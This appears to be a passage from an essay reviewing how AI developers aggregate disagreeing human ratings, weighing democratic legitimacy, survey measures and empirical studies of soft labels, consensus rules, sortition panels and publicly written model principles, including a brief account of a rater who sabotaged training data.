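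Part of this is hard to dispute. The date of a treaty doesn't need to be put to a vote, and raters often reward answers that flatter them or sound confident. Kazeev and Phan want developers to check accuracy against outside standards, such as whether a model's forecasts come true, instead of raters' approval.

Respect for the law is a weaker part of the floor because some laws are unjust. Kazeev and Phan use it mainly to mean that a model shouldn't help people fabricate evidence or escape rules that bind everyone else, and they treat unjust laws as a separate problem. They also accept that developers can't enforce honesty perfectly, because users would abandon an assistant that scolded them for wanting a sales pitch. Someone must therefore decide how strict to be, and the floor doesn't specify who should.

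It doesn't help choose between the jokes either, because both are legal and neither contains a factual claim. The same is true of many of the items raters disagree about most, so a developer that adopted the floor would still need a fair way to decide them.

### The democratic reply, and Himmelreich's objections

A supporter of democracy can accept that the public sometimes chooses badly. Developers also sometimes choose badly, and the people affected can't vote them out. Constitutions already protect some rights from ordinary majorities, so a floor that ordinary majorities can't override is compatible with democracy if the public helps write it and can amend it. On this view, people have a claim to share control over rules that shape their lives, even if a small group of experts would write slightly better ones.

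People affected by an AI system may also know things that experts overlook. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (2026) describes a jury of Brussels residents who discussed an AI system for distributing electricity during shortages. The paper criticizes expert-led approaches to AI ethics for often excluding those affected. Engineers can predict how much power a district will use, but they can't determine from that prediction whether a bakery or a block of flats should lose power first.

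The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich disagrees with the usual conclusion. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), Himmelreich makes five objections to calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. Such calls don't answer any real demand for legitimacy. More participation duplicates the role of institutions that already govern AI. It takes a lot of time and money, which creates injustices of its own. It is morally short-sighted, because the public can overlook important problems. And it is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompt people to ask for it.

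The objection about the time and effort of taking part clearly applies to consultations by AI companies. People with spare time, good English and an interest in technology are the easiest to recruit, and OpenAI's reading requirement excluded most of the world's population. Paying a random sample of people to take part would help, but nobody can sit on a panel for every rule in a long document.

The first two objections are less convincing here. The community in the joke can't opt out of what a chatbot tells other people about it, even though the company that sells the chatbot doesn't coerce its users as a state can, and users can switch to another product. Existing institutions could in principle protect that community, but the European laws that protect raters currently let the developer decide whether to take any account of the raters' dissent.

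Himmelreich would improve the democratic quality of the bodies that make and carry out public decisions rather than add more participation. For instance, a regulator answerable to an elected parliament could require developers to publish and justify how they handle disagreement on contested subjects. That seems a better use of most people's time than ranking chatbot answers. This approach also leaves room for panels on a few divisive questions, as long as the developer promises in advance to follow their verdicts. A developer unwilling to promise this can still learn a great deal from a consultation, but should call the consultation research.

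### Survey questions that could expose a cosmetic process

A survey that only asks whether a process was fair can't show whether people had real influence or only the impression of it. Martel and colleagues improved on this by asking people to suppose that they disagree, which stops a company from taking credit for popular decisions. But people can be wrong about who holds power whether or not they like the result. The following measures would help detect this mistake.

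| What to measure | How to measure it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Voice and influence, separately | Ask whether people could express their views, and whether those views could have changed the result | People feel heard but see no influence |
| Beliefs about who decides | Ask whether the model would have changed if the panel had voted the other way, then compare the answers with the company's rules | Most people say yes, but the company could have ignored the vote |
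| The effect of the facts | Tell a random half of respondents who had the final say and how many recommendations the company refused | Ratings are much lower in the informed half |
| Change over time | Ask panel members before and after they learn what the company did with their advice | Ratings drop once they find out |

Yurrita and colleagues show why the first row is useful. Their participants clearly recognised that an appeal made the bank's decision easier to correct, but still doubted that Kim had a voice. An average over all the questions about procedure would have hidden this difference.

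The third row is probably the most revealing. Suppose people who know only that a panel was representative rate it 4.2 out of 7 on average, while people who also learn that the company refused eight of its ten recommendations rate it 3.1. The higher rating then depended on not knowing about the refusals. If the two groups give the same rating, the result is harder to interpret, because people may trust the company's reasons or may not care who decides. A third group could rate a panel whose verdicts bind the company. If that panel scores no higher than one the company can ignore, the ratings don't show whether the public has gained any power.

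Surveys of this kind depend on the company telling researchers the truth. To check that, an outsider would need to see the panel's recommendations, the company's replies and the rules it used in training. The best evidence that the panel had influence would be a rule the company opposed but adopted anyway.

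## Whether fairer handling of disagreement yields better-aligned models

Fairer handling of disagreement might improve the model itself, not just public approval of the company, in two ways. First, dissenting ratings may contain information that a majority vote throws away. Some experimental evidence supports this, although it is hard to interpret. Second, raters who feel fairly treated may give more careful and honest answers, but the evidence for this is thin.

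### What "better aligned" could mean

Researchers have measured alignment in at least four ways: how toxic a model's answers are, how well they suit each group of people, whether the model's predictions are uncertain where people disagree, and whether the model follows principles that the public chose.

The joke example shows that these measures can conflict. The polite refusal is the least toxic answer, but none of the 100 raters likes it best. The gentle joke suits both groups fairly well. A model that predicts a 60–40 split has the right amount of uncertainty, but it still has to write one joke. If the public had chosen "be entertaining" and "respect every religion" as principles, people could use them to argue for either joke. An improvement on one measure therefore doesn't show that a model is better aligned overall.

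Direct tests are rare, partly because suitable data is scarce. *Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of how experts and crowdworkers compare AI answers, notes that few public preference datasets keep each rater's judgment. In one that does, two experts rated each item and disagreed on 50.1 percent of them, so a majority label would depend on the tie-breaking rule for about half the items.

### Toxicity when every rating counts

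*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) probably reports the most direct test. The study recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five answers to prompts about gender, scoring them for toxicity and four other qualities on a five-point scale. Each of the 1,761 items had about three raters. Raters gave different scores in 85.3 percent of cases, though this figure counts "agree" and "strongly agree" as a disagreement.

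The researchers prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and used DPO to train seven models on each version. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change in score from before this training. The amounts of data are estimates based on the study's totals.

| How the researchers handled disagreement | Approximate number of toxicity labels | Change in toxicity |
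|---|---|---|
| Kept every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings and rounded | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Took the most common rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Used one rater's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Kept only unanimous items | 240 to 270 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53 percent more than majority vote and about six times as much as full consensus. But it also left about three times as much training data as majority vote and roughly twenty times as much as full consensus. In their supplement, Ali and colleagues acknowledge that requiring consensus leaves fewer examples, but they don't give the number for each method or report trying to equalise the numbers. They did equalise the number of ratings in a separate experiment on demographic groups. Full consensus could therefore have done poorly because it had less data as easily as because it excluded dissent.

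The amount of data is much less likely to explain why averaging succeeded. Averaging and majority vote both leave one label per item, yet averaging reduced toxicity by 45 percent more. It also did nearly as well as keeping every rating, which suggests that tripling the number of labels added little. The amount of usable data may still have differed, because DPO can't use a pair of answers with tied ratings, and averaging and majority vote may have produced different numbers of ties.

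Ali and colleagues conclude that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives that are useful for safety. That may be right, since someone who finds an answer extremely toxic can shift an average without changing the most common rating. But averaging may have done better mainly because it reduces random error. With three raters and five possible scores, there is often no most common rating, and the researchers broke ties at random. If three people score an answer 1, 2 and 5, majority vote picks one of those numbers by chance, while averaging gives about 3. With two raters, any disagreement is a tie. Random tie-breaking would explain why majority vote did little better than using one rater's score. The advantage of averaging might shrink on yes-or-no questions with dozens of raters.

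Toxicity also fell more when the rating scale had more points, by 0.242 with five, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two. The researchers made the shorter scales by merging the original answers, and they dropped neutral ratings from the two-point version, so it again had less data. Still, the result gives companies a practical reason to let raters express how strongly they feel.

"Every rating" here means every rating that passed quality control. Ali and colleagues removed about 25 percent of the people they recruited for failing attention checks, finishing too quickly or giving suspiciously uniform answers. Their results are consistent with removing inattentive raters and keeping the disagreement among the rest, but don't support keeping every rating collected.

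It is uncertain how far the results apply to commercial chatbots. Most of the seven models were versions without the usual safety training, so they had plenty of room to improve, and all the prompts concerned gender. Two human experts checked GPT-4o-mini's scores on only 50 answers and agreed with them 85 percent of the time. People also do not always want lower toxicity. The raters described the answers but did not decide what a model should be allowed to write, and Balagopalan and colleagues' experiments suggest that models trained on descriptions can be stricter than people would be.

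### Fit to each group

In their experiment on demographic groups, Ali and colleagues trained separate models on each group's ratings and found that the choice of raters changes a model. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', with a similar gap between models trained on White and Black raters' ratings. These differences are smaller than the gap of 0.084 between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote. GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, so the results don't show whether dissenting raters got a model they liked better, for example whether women preferred the model trained on women's ratings.

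Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, tried to measure directly how well reward models fit different groups of raters. They simulated 60 raters in three groups of 20, with one group preferring concise answers, one detailed answers and one technical answers. The simulated raters made 971 comparisons between pairs of answers. The researchers trained one reward model on everyone's choices, then sorted the raters into three clusters and trained a separate reward model for each.

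Replacing the single model with separate models raised the share of choices predicted correctly from 46.9 to 67.9 percent and narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. Gopinadh and colleagues conclude that averaging preferences is procedurally unfair because it lets the majority dominate.

The study doesn't support that conclusion. The paper calls one group the majority and the others minorities, but all three were the same size, so there was no majority to dominate. The single model got 46.9 percent of two-way choices right, and guessing would get 50 percent, so it had learned nothing useful on average. Its score came from roughly 240 comparisons by about 15 simulated raters held back for testing, and with that few comparisons, guessing could easily produce the same score. Almost any working method would look good against such a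 baseline.

The study also measures fairness by outcomes, comparing how accurately the models predicted each group's choices, which is closer to distributive justice than to procedural justice. The raters had no voice or right of appeal, and because they were simulated, they could not report whether they felt fairly treated. The researchers did not train a language model, and their reward models were simple statistical models that worked from numerical summaries of the text. The study illustrates that one scoring rule cannot fit people who want opposite things, but the formal work on aggregation had already established this more rigorously.

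Studies of real raters report more modest results. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) found that grouping raters by how often they agreed with one another gave better predictions on subjective language tasks than either majority labels or a separate model of each rater. However, *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found strong evidence that models of individual raters are most accurate for people whose answers others tend to share, and least accurate for dissenters. Having more ratings from a person made no significant difference to accuracy. A company therefore can't assume that collecting more ratings from dissenters will make its model represent them well.

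Even accurate predictions for each group may not affect what a chatbot writes. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that training on diverse ratings can still produce a model that treats one acceptable answer as the only one.

### Uncertainty about contested items

A model could at least make less confident predictions when people disagree. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, tested this with HateXplain, a dataset in which three raters classified each of about 20,000 online posts as hateful, offensive or normal. They trained three classifiers based on BERT, an older language model. The first was trained on majority labels and the second on soft labels, which record the share of raters who chose each answer. The third predicted individual raters' answers and averaged those predictions.

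The researchers looked especially closely at posts that raters split two to one between "hateful" and "offensive". Raters had highlighted the words behind their decisions, and in 73 percent of the pairs who chose different labels, the highlighted words overlapped substantially. These raters seem to have noticed the same words but judged them differently, so carelessness is unlikely to explain most of the splits.

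| | Majority labels | Soft labels | Individual raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when raters agreed | 80 percent | 80 percent | 83 percent |
| Accuracy when raters disagreed | 58 percent | 58 percent | 55 percent |
| Average confidence when wrong about a hateful–offensive split | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The model trained on majority labels was the most confident when it was wrong. This is dangerous because a moderator is less likely to check a decision when the model's confidence is 71 percent than when it is 50 percent. Keeping the disagreement reduced this overconfidence but did not make the models more accurate on disputed posts, and modelling individual raters made them slightly less accurate.

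Accuracy here seems to mean matching the majority label, so a model that sides with a dissenting rater counts as wrong. If so, the test partly penalises the individual-rater model for doing what its designers wanted. The confidence scores cover only the models' mistakes, but checking calibration requires their correct answers too, because a well-calibrated model is right about 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident. A model that was unsure about everything would score well on this measure.

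Compared with the raters' split, all three models were also still too confident when they chose the less popular label for one of these posts. Only one of the three raters had chosen that label, so a model that reflected the split would have given it a probability of about 0.33. Muhumuza and colleagues hypothesize that RLHF produces the same overconfidence, but they did not test chatbots or reward models.

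Other studies of soft labels have found mixed results. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) tested a model for detecting arguments with an unstated premise. With soft labels, the model detected 71 percent of the most disputed kind, up from 61 percent. The two versions of the model also had different training objectives, so the information about disagreement may not explain the whole improvement. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexist comments in Arabic, found a reliable change in overall fit in only 5 of 16 comparisons. Soft labels brought some models closer to the raters on contested comments but moved them further away on unanimous ones. These models also overestimated how many comments were contested.

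Training a model to expect disagreement could make it less safe if it then hesitates over a question that has a clear answer, such as whether a dose of medicine is dangerous. Soft labels therefore seem better suited to contested items than to a whole dataset.

### Principles that the public chose

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which 1,002 US adults helped write principles for an Anthropic model. They used Polis, a website where people propose statements and vote on one another's. The sample was broadly representative by age, gender, income and region, but excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants had to cast at least 30 votes before adding a statement. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant or offensive statements, which left 275.

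To choose among these, the researchers sorted participants into two groups by how they voted and gave each statement a score:

group-aware consensus = chance that a member of group 1 agrees × chance that a member of group 2 agrees

The cut-off was about 0.72. A statement supported by 95 percent of one group and 70 percent of the other would score 0.67 and fail, even though 85 percent of all participants would support it if the first group made up 60 percent of them. Under this rule, a small group can block a statement as easily as a large one.

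That protects minorities from principles they dislike, but it leaves out the most divisive subjects. If 90 percent of the 40 raters wanted a ban on jokes about their community and only 40 percent of the 60 agreed, the ban would score 0.36. A principle allowing such jokes would probably fail too, leaving the model with no public guidance on the question. Huang and colleagues also did not ask participants how to resolve conflicts between the principles that passed.

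The researchers trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's own, keeping everything else the same. The two lists shared about half their ideas, but the public's put more emphasis on impartiality and access for disabled people. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a test that checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information. The two models did about equally well in general knowledge and mathematics, and human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. The result for harm is unclear because the paper's table labels a 22-point difference as harmfulness, while its text discusses harmlessness.

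On opinion survey questions, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group. This would have been a failure on a test of resemblance to the public, but Huang and colleagues think it happened because the model more often declined to give an opinion, in line with the public's wish for impartiality. People may want a chatbot to behave in certain ways without wanting it to share their opinions.

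The experiment doesn't show that public participation itself reduced bias. The public chose principles such as being "as unbiased and objective as possible", and the model might have behaved the same way if Anthropic's staff had written them. A fair procedure can still deserve credit for producing good principles, but one comparison can't show that fair procedures usually produce them. The researchers also had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles.

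Ghafouri and colleagues also warn that a vote for "respect autonomy" may not predict what people want in a particular conversation, because people readily endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered. They suggest forcing people to choose between principles and checking whether equivalent wordings receive the same support.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that Anthropic began moving in January 2026 from a simple list of principles to a document meant to teach the model how to think. The 2023 experiment is therefore evidence about an older method.

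In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) started with a public dataset of 1,394 people's ratings of chatbot answers. They used a lottery like those for citizens' assemblies to draw a panel of 145 raters who matched the US adult population on seven characteristics, including religion, age and education. They trained one model on the panel's ratings alone, another on everyone's ratings, and a third on everyone's ratings weighted by each person's chance of selection. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then judged which model's answers best fitted the public's 75 principles from Collective Constitutional AI.

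The judge preferred the panel's model to the one trained on everyone's ratings 61.8 percent of the time, but preferred the weighted version to that same model only 52.0 percent of the time. If representativeness explains the panel's success, the two should have done about equally well, because Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted version has the same training objective as the average panel the lottery could draw. They drew only one panel for their main experiments, however, and it may have been a lucky draw.

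Differences in training may also explain part of the result. The panel supplied 5,737 pairs of answers, compared with 57,750 from all raters. Because the researchers gave every model the same number of training steps, the panel's model was trained on each pair about ten times as often. When they shortened its training to compensate, the ranking stayed the same but the gaps shrank slightly. The small gain from weighting has another possible cause, since the weighted version also stopped people who rated many answers from counting for more. Only 56 of the 145 panel members lived in the United States. The study is a promising sign that whose ratings a company uses can affect how well a model fits public principles, but the reason is uncertain.

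OpenAI has tried letting the public write a separate set of criteria for each prompt. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) drew on the company's 2025 consultation, in which participants had also rated criteria for a good answer and could add their own. The team made one version of each set that kept conflicting criteria and another that cut the set to at most four compatible ones. In a test on new answers, the two versions matched the crowd's ranking of each pair 75 and 76 percent of the time.

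Keeping the conflicts therefore gave no advantage, but the test could hardly have detected one. The crowd's ranking was an average, so a method that better captured dissenters' views would not have scored higher for doing so. Hitzig and colleagues used the criteria to score existing models and did not report training a new one.

Developers can now measure how closely a model follows its written principles, which Huang and colleagues could not. OpenAI reports that GPT-4o complied with its Model Spec 72 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 percent. Part of the rise may reflect changes to the Model Spec since GPT-4o was trained. The principles are also OpenAI's own, so a high score does not show that the public would have chosen them.

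### From fair treatment to better ratings

Fairness might also improve a model by changing how raters work. In reviews of workplace studies, fair procedures had only a weak link to good performance and a somewhat clearer link to less misconduct. Research on online rating work contains many claims about these links but few tests of them.

*CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) argues that low pay, unequal power and badly organised work can prevent raters from doing good work. *The State of Pilot Study Reporting in Crowdsourcing* (2023) warns that underpaying raters puts data quality at risk, and cites research on people whose work was unfairly rejected after qualification tests. Both claims are plausible, but neither paper tests them.

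The evidence on whether higher pay improves data quality is mixed. *DialCrowd 2.0* (2022), which presents a set of tools for designing rating tasks, cites one study in which higher pay significantly improved the data, another in which quality rose with pay up to a point and then fell, and several in which quality did not change. Pay is also a poor measure of procedural justice, because a company can pay well and still reject work without explanation.

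Evidence about explanations is slightly more encouraging. *DialCrowd 2.0* reports that a 2016 study found that showing raters good and bad examples, with reasons, improved quality more than methods such as gold questions. Giving raters a clear standard is part of treating them fairly, but they may have done better because they understood the task, whether or not they felt fairly treated. By contrast, a menu for sending feedback to the people running a task was not immediately linked to better data.

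Kummerfeld (2021), in *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, asked whether a company could be fairer to workers without losing quality. Many well-paid tasks are open only to people who have already completed many others. Kummerfeld estimated that workers spend about 2.25 months of full-time effort on poorly paid tasks to qualify, and found on two language tasks that it was possible to reduce this burden and still collect high-quality data. This doesn't show that fair treatment makes people work better, but a company doesn't need such evidence to drop an unfair requirement that does little for quality.

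### The contractor who chose the worst answers

Dishonest ratings can do more damage than careless ones. An anonymous contractor who had worked on models for several AI companies told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst answer to sabotage the training, and at other times paid no attention and chose at random. They doubted that it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too.

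If the account is true, it shows that a rater can sabotage ratings, but not how many do. Cox might have found one saboteur on a project with 10,000 raters whether there was only one or a thousand. People who talk to a reporter about their work are not a random sample of raters, and an anonymous source's ratings are hard to check. Ali and colleagues removed 25 percent of their recruits, but that figure doesn't measure sabotage either, because their checks looked for inattention. Someone who reads each answer carefully in order to pick the worst could pass all of those checks.

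The account is also weak evidence that unfair treatment causes sabotage. The contractor told Cox that they had felt guilty about this kind of work when they started, and in the reported remarks they do not mention a rejected task or an ignored complaint. Someone who objects to AI itself might keep sabotaging it even if the appeals system were fair.

The contractor may be underestimating the effect of such behaviour if it is at all common. If honest raters pick the better of two answers 80 percent of the time and three people rate each item, the majority is right about 90 percent of the time. That falls to about 85 percent if 5 percent of raters always pick the worse answer, and to 88 percent if those raters choose at random instead. With hundreds of raters per item, the majority would almost always be right despite them, but companies rarely pay for that many.

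A company that keeps every rating will also keep those from saboteurs. It can identify saboteurs with ordinary gold questions, which have known correct answers. Someone who deliberately picks the wrong answer half the time and chooses at random otherwise would get about 25 percent of two-way questions right, which is worse than guessing and easy to spot over 30 questions. Contested items cannot reveal sabotage, since a saboteur who picks a cutting joke because it seems the worst answer gives the same rating as someone who finds it funny.
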